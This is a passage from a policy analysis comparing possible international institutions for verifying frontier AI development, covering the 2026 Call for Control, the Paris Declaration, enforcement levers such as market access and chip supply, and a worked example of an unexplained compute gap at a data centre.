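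Countries without frontier developers also have fewer people who know how frontier training works, so inspectors from those countries may be the easiest to fool with a false record. Training them at American or Chinese companies would fix that but weaken their independence. And a country trying to build its own models, as Australia is, would still find a rival's methods useful. The case for a mixed team is therefore stronger than the case for any one neutral country. Australia could supply people and test sites to a team that also included inspectors China trusted, and the equipment would limit what information any of them could take home.

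## Choosing the institution and acting on its findings

A mixed team of inspectors would still need an employer, a budget and somebody to report to. Other fields offer several institutional models, and governments and companies have begun to try some of them for AI.

| Model | Members | Access | Funding | Speed | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the IAEA | Nearly every state, by treaty | Inspectors enter declared sites and some undeclared ones | Members' dues, set mostly by wealth | The IAEA opened less than four years after the first proposal | A board reports the state to the UN Security Council |
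| Certification of national regulators, as in civil aviation | Any state with a regulator | Auditors see the regulator's laws, staff and files | Members' dues, while each state pays for its own regulator | Compulsory aviation audits began in 1999, 55 years after the founding treaty | Other states restrict the country's products |
| Peer review with listing, as in anti-money-laundering | A core group, with regional bodies covering most other countries | Visiting experts see what the state shows them | A small secretariat, and experts on loan from governments | First standards within a year | A public list, which banks and investors act on |
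| Coalition of willing states | Whoever the founders invite | Whatever members grant one another | The founders | Months, if members need no new laws | Loss of shared models, chips or test results |
| Company commitments under national supervision | Companies that sign, and their home governments | Whatever national law or a contract allows | Companies and national budgets | Weeks or months | A national fine, or nothing |

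### What each model can compel

Only an inspectorate gives outsiders the right to enter facilities. An AI inspectorate might cost no more than the roughly €150 million a year that the IAEA's members spend on its nuclear inspections. If 15 frontier developers each needed continuous auditing at $5 million a year, in line with the earlier estimates, the total would be $75 million, not counting visits to data centres.

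Time is a bigger problem than money. The IAEA opened in July 1957, about 3.6 years after President Eisenhower proposed it. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability by a factor of three to six each year, the requirement would fall 50- to 630-fold over the same period. A compute threshold set in the first round of talks would then be useless by the first inspection. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets out a very strict treaty, suggests a partial remedy: negotiators could leave the numbers out of the main text, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA.

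Inspectors' rights also extend only to what their treaty covers. In March 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reported on how AI affects its work, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes*. AI tools can help people find routes to dangerous chemicals with less expertise than they once needed. But the OPCW can't make a private company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations or the results of its adversarial tests.

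Certification would add a penalty to the aviation-style audits of national regulators described earlier. A country whose AI regulator passed would get a certificate, and members would agree not to import AI services from uncertified countries, and perhaps not to sell them chips. The United States has used similar pressure in aviation. In May 2021 its aviation authority decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023, though existing flights continued. The International Civil Aviation Organization had written the standards, but the United States enforced them by limiting access to its large market.

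Peer review can be effective without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 governments and regional organisations, sets standards against money laundering. Officials from different countries review one another's systems, and FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious gaps and a "black list" of the worst. It can't fine anyone, but banks treat listed countries as risky. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates each spent roughly two to three years on the grey list and left it after tightening their controls.

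FATF has been more hesitant with a large state. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but over the next two years it did not blacklist Russia, despite Ukraine's requests. AI also has no equivalent of banks, which check foreign customers because their regulators punish them if they don't. Cloud providers and hospitals could do similar checks, but only if somebody penalised them for using a supplier from a listed country.

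A coalition can start sooner because it leaves out reluctant states, but those may be the states whose developers most need checking. Company commitments can start sooner still. Companies signed the White House Accord over a single lunch. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the results of its audits go to company boards, and that no government body is responsible for reading them or punishing failures.

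In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expected several overlapping institutions to emerge instead of a single solution. That has largely happened. The overlap lets each institution do what it is good at, but it also lets a developer cite the least strict one and ignore the others.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) also consider an international monopoly, a more drastic model in which a single body would control the most advanced AI. Many scholars and officials wanted the same for nuclear technology in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a treaty between rival developers, but states would give up some sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, verified restrictions or a non-proliferation regime is most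 feasible. No government with a frontier developer has yet offered to hand that developer over to an international body.

### The Call for Control

The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the most prominent proposal for a new institution on 21 September 2026. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited some of his colleagues by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes. Carney has separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

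*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories at its launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The count of 21 countries given earlier comes from Stanciuc, writing a day later. Another country may have joined overnight, since the Call was open to further leaders.

Germany, Australia, Canada and Spain are on the list, and so are Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova. They make three requests:

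- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when AI crosses capability thresholds.

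The leaders only ask UN members to "explore" an institution, and enabling verification could mean anything from employing inspectors to publishing a manual for inspectors employed by others. They do not say who would set the thresholds, who would pay or what would happen to a state that refused. They also direct their call for mandatory testing at companies, although only governments can make it mandatory, and the leaders with laws of their own could have started by requiring it at home.

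The vagueness probably helped to bring in countries as different as Iceland and Bahrain. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for coordination and capacity-building on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but wanted practical solutions. As a practical next step, the signatories could offer their own data centres and regulators for a trial inspection, which would show whether they accept for themselves what they are asking of the United States and China.

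### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, governments and companies signed a joint text in Paris. The French presidency published it as a "call" (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as a "declaration".

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatory states. The signatory companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The signatures of France, Japan and the United Kingdom are a gain, because all three had stayed out of the Call's launch. But the United States, China and all Chinese developers are missing from the list. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and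 OpenAI signed.

The declaration has three main commitments.

**A common framework for evaluation and risk management.** Signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test tools, results and protocols for adversarial testing. They want the Network to help make results comparable across regions. A health ministry without its own laboratory could use the repository, provided that companies submit their bad results as well as their good ones.

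**Everyone involved has responsibilities according to their role.** Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, even when the harm crosses borders.

**Shared information and early warning.** Signatories will share timely information about serious incidents and work towards a common way to classify them. Governments promise whistleblowers secure channels and protection from retaliation. The signatories commit only to "explore" whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

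The shutdown promise goes further than most because it covers models that customers never see. An outside auditor could check it by arriving unannounced, asking the developer to stop a group of agents and timing how long it takes. The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker because developers will support such evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate" and consistent with their existing arrangements. A company could therefore argue that it already complies.

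The text relies on national supervision, because developers commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. If a developer's home government has recognised no such standard, this commitment requires nothing of the developer. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth. That is a fair description of the enforcement, but journalists and courts can still compare a company's behaviour with a dated promise about shutdown.

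### An American coalition or a Chinese organisation

The heads of leading American developers have proposed a different arrangement. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that at a private lunch during the G7 summit in Évian in June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards. The article likens the coalition to a NATO for AI. Amodei suggested that members cooperate on access to frontier models and on chip trade, and exclude China. Altman described a broader forum that would set globally accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis.

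By mid-July all three executives had published plans. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that they agreed that independent outsiders should test frontier models before release and that a single body should set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Each wanted the United States in charge. Amodei's plan would give government the most power, letting a federal agency block a release as the aviation authority can ground an aircraft.

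An American agency would have legal power over most of the leading developers, which no signatory of the Call or the Paris Declaration has. It could demand records, enter offices and stop a release, and America's allies could rely on its findings. The weakness is that they would have to rely on them, leaving a Dutch hospital or a Kenyan regulator dependent on an American official's judgement of an American company. The proposal came days after Washington's export controls cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models, which had already made Europeans worry about a US "kill switch".

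Excluding China would make it easier to agree on the rules, but the coalition could then verify what happens inside Chinese data centres only through intelligence. Restricting chips at the same time would give China another reason to refuse inspections. In September, Amodei asked the Security Council for ways states could verify one another's commitments. That request is compatible with excluding China from the coalition if the coalition handles trade and a separate agreement with China handles verification, but China might demand trade concessions in return for access.

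The White House has not adopted the executives' plan as an international policy. Zeff and colleagues quote Støre, who summarizes what he hears from the American president as "the only thing that matters is beating China". Gold (2026) points out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI alone contrasts even with Xi Jinping's position. Isolation does little harm to the United States as long as other countries need American models.

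Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China suggested the city for the organisation's headquarters. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials emphasised shared development, coordinated rules and help for poorer countries, but did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories.

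Many governments would find the offer attractive, because training and affordable models are more immediately useful to them than an inspectorate. It could also let China spread its technology and standards, much as Washington hopes to do with American ones. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the split in its title. A country could join both groups, but if each accepted only its own test results, developers would face two sets of rules and no outside body would check either superpower's developers.

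In November, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security, that rules can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. Process rules have an advantage while governments disagree about institutions, because a requirement to keep training logs or to test a model before staff use it would mean the same thing to an American agency, a Chinese regulator or a UN inspector. But like the ISO management standard, they would also need to be paired with limits on test results.

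### Making a finding matter

A finding changes behaviour only if somebody acts on it. Five kinds of pressure are available, and the hardest case for each is a large state that refuses to cooperate.

The threat of losing **market access** puts the strongest pressure on a company. The European Commission can already ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. Suppose a developer earns €40 billion a year, 30% of it in countries that act together. If those countries excluded it, it would lose €12 billion a year, far more than an audit costs, so it would want to comply. But its government might forbid it to admit foreign inspectors. The company would then lose the sales, hospitals using the model in the excluding countries would lose access to it, and the company's government could retaliate with tariffs.

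**Chip supply** restrictions appeal to people who see nuclear control as a precedent. CNAS's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) describes how countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling access to uranium and plutonium, and presents this as a template for AI. A ban on new chips would eventually hurt a country that imports all its chips, but the country would keep the ones it had. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million frontier chips to China. If each matched an H100, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three days at the usual 40% utilisation. In practice they are scattered among many owners, but a ban on new chips would still achieve little in the short term.

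A chip ban against the United States is barely conceivable. The Netherlands signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration, and the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that every advanced chip factory needs, so the coalition nominally controls its supply. But ASML relies on American components, and the Netherlands relies on American military protection.

**Procurement** requires no treaty, and a public buyer can act as soon as its current contract ends. It works best on companies that want to sell to foreign governments. A large state can reduce the effect on its own developers by buying more from them.

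**Insurance** has helped enforce rules at sea. Under an international convention on oil pollution, large tankers must carry proof of insurance, and ports can turn away those without it. Insurers could similarly require an audit before covering a frontier developer or a hospital that uses its model. They will have reason to do so only if courts can make someone pay for the damage a model causes, which is why the Paris Declaration's sentence on liability matters. A large state could get around insurers' requirements by insuring its developers itself. When Western governments restricted insurance for Russian oil shipments in 2022, Russia kept exporting oil, increasingly on older tankers with obscure insurers.

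**Publicity** requires few resources and can reach voters, investors and employees inside the refusing state. It works badly if the finding is uncertain or rests on secret intelligence. A government can also call the inspectors biased, and people may believe the government if the inspectors have made even one false accusation.

None of these would reliably force the United States or China to admit an inspector. The remaining option is reciprocity, which the two nuclear superpowers relied on. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how American and Russian officials oversaw the START treaties through a joint commission that decided by consensus. When Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023, no court or council punished it. The United States responded by withholding information it had been sharing.

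Under such an agreement, the penalty for cheating is that the other side stops restraining itself. This deters a state only if it values the other side's restraint more than it values cheating, and if the other side would notice the cheating in time. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear historical example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it. AI could be an exception if both governments came to fear losing control of their own systems, since that danger doesn't depend on what the rival does.

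### One disputed finding under two institutions

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations. The operator of a declared data centre with 100,000 chips accounts for 90% of its chip-hours over 90 days. The missing 10% comes to 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for a run of about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The operator says, perhaps truthfully, that it was doing ordinary analysis for the defence ministry and that the records are secret.

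An inspectorate would ask for an explanation within days and offer to re-run a sample of the work in a sealed room. If the host government refused, the inspectors could not show that a forbidden run had taken place, but they could report that the host had failed to rule one out. Their governing board would then debate the report, vote and refer the case to the Security Council.

Iran's case suggests how long the rest might take. An opposition group revealed Iran's undeclared nuclear sites in August 2002, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. A 2015 deal eased the sanctions in return for limits and inspections, but the United States later withdrew from it. An AI developer could train several generations of models in the four years before the first sanctions. If the host were China or the United States, it could veto sanctions.

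**Under certification**, the international auditors would not ask about the 21.6 million chip-hours directly, but whether the national regulator had noticed the gap, whether the law let it see military work and whether it had used that power. If the regulator had quietly checked the records and found nothing wrong, the country would keep its certificate and foreigners would have to trust the regulator. If it had accepted the ministry's word, the auditors could judge the regulator inadequate without knowing what the chips had done.

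Other members could then restrict imports, perhaps beginning with new contracts, as the United States did with Mexican flights. They could act within months because they would not need a Security Council vote. However, the restriction would apply to every developer in the country, including a small firm that sells X-ray software and has never trained a large model. It would also not help anyone find the forbidden model if one existed.

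The inspectorate would give the world a clearer account of an unresolved question, while certification would penalize a failure of supervision more quickly. A medium-sized exporter would probably fear certification more. The inspectorate's report could matter more to a superpower, even without sanctions, because its rival would use the report to decide whether to keep to the agreement.

Both institutions need a rule for handling uncertainty. Members of the inspectorate could agree beforehand that an unexplained gap above a certain size counts as a breach after 30 days. The host could then keep its military secrets by accepting a known penalty, such as shutting down the corresponding share of its chips until the next inspection. Certifiers could require at least one official in the regulator to have clearance for military work. These rules would be much easier to negotiate before anyone knew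 whose data centre was involved.

### Objections to an international institution

Governments object most strongly on grounds of sovereignty. The American and Russian positions at the UN rule out a powerful central body for now, and both governments' concern about spying is reasonable. But governments have accepted some inspections despite concerns about sovereignty. The United States admits OPCW inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997. Under conditions Congress added in 1998, the president may refuse an inspection that threatens national security, and chemical samples may not leave the country for analysis.

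An AI treaty with the same exceptions would be easier to ratify but might be worthless, because some frontier developers also do military work and a president could cite national security to keep inspectors out of the sites they most needed to see. The methods in the previous section offer a better compromise, since inspectors could check a claim without taking secrets away. States might also be more willing to accept national inspectors audited by foreigners than foreign inspectors, which is an argument for certification.

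Companies and some governments worry that checks would slow innovation. If a model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, a 30-day test before release uses up a sixth of its lead. Patients could also wait longer for a useful medical system. Testers could reduce the delay by working alongside the developer during training, leaving only the final checks for the end. The Paris signatories present safety as a foundation for wider adoption. This is plausible for hospitals, which may hesitate to buy a product that nobody independent has examined, but less convincing for consumer chatbots, which people adopted quickly without that assurance.

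Inspection could also entrench the companies that are already ahead. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, an AP article on Global News, raises the question of what the companies stand to gain from warning about their own systems. One possible advantage is that fixed audit costs are a smaller share of a large company's revenue. The cheapest frontier audit in the earlier estimates, at $300,000, would take 6% of revenue from a start-up earning $5 million a year but only 0.003% from a company earning $10 billion. A licensing body staffed by former employees of the largest developers might also base its rules on those developers' methods.

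Regulators can avoid much of this by applying the expensive duties only above a capability threshold and by basing fees on revenue. Smaller developers such as Black Forest Labs and Synthesia signed in Paris, which is weak evidence that they did not regard those commitments as a trap, since the text demands so little that they may have seen no burden in signing. A stronger protection would be to keep current developers off the body that sets the thresholds, while letting them give evidence to it. The objection is also weaker for inspection than for licensing, because inspectors would have no reason to visit a start-up that trains no frontier model.

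The exclusion of poorer states is harder to fix by changing procedures. FATF's members write standards for more than 200 jurisdictions, most of which have no seat of their own. Görgen describes governments of the Global South as bystanders while the US government endorses the companies' self-regulation. Kenya, South Africa and Moldova signed the Call, and Sierra Leone signed in Paris, but signing does not give them a laboratory or a vote on the thresholds.

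The nuclear bargain is a useful precedent for governments considering whether to join an AI institution. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA still helps its members with cancer treatment and crop research. An AI institution could offer test facilities, trained staff and access to models in return for participation. After the sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June, governments would have good reason to ask for that access in writing, with a notice period and a right of appeal. They would have more leverage before joining than afterwards, because a new institution needs their membership to call itself global.
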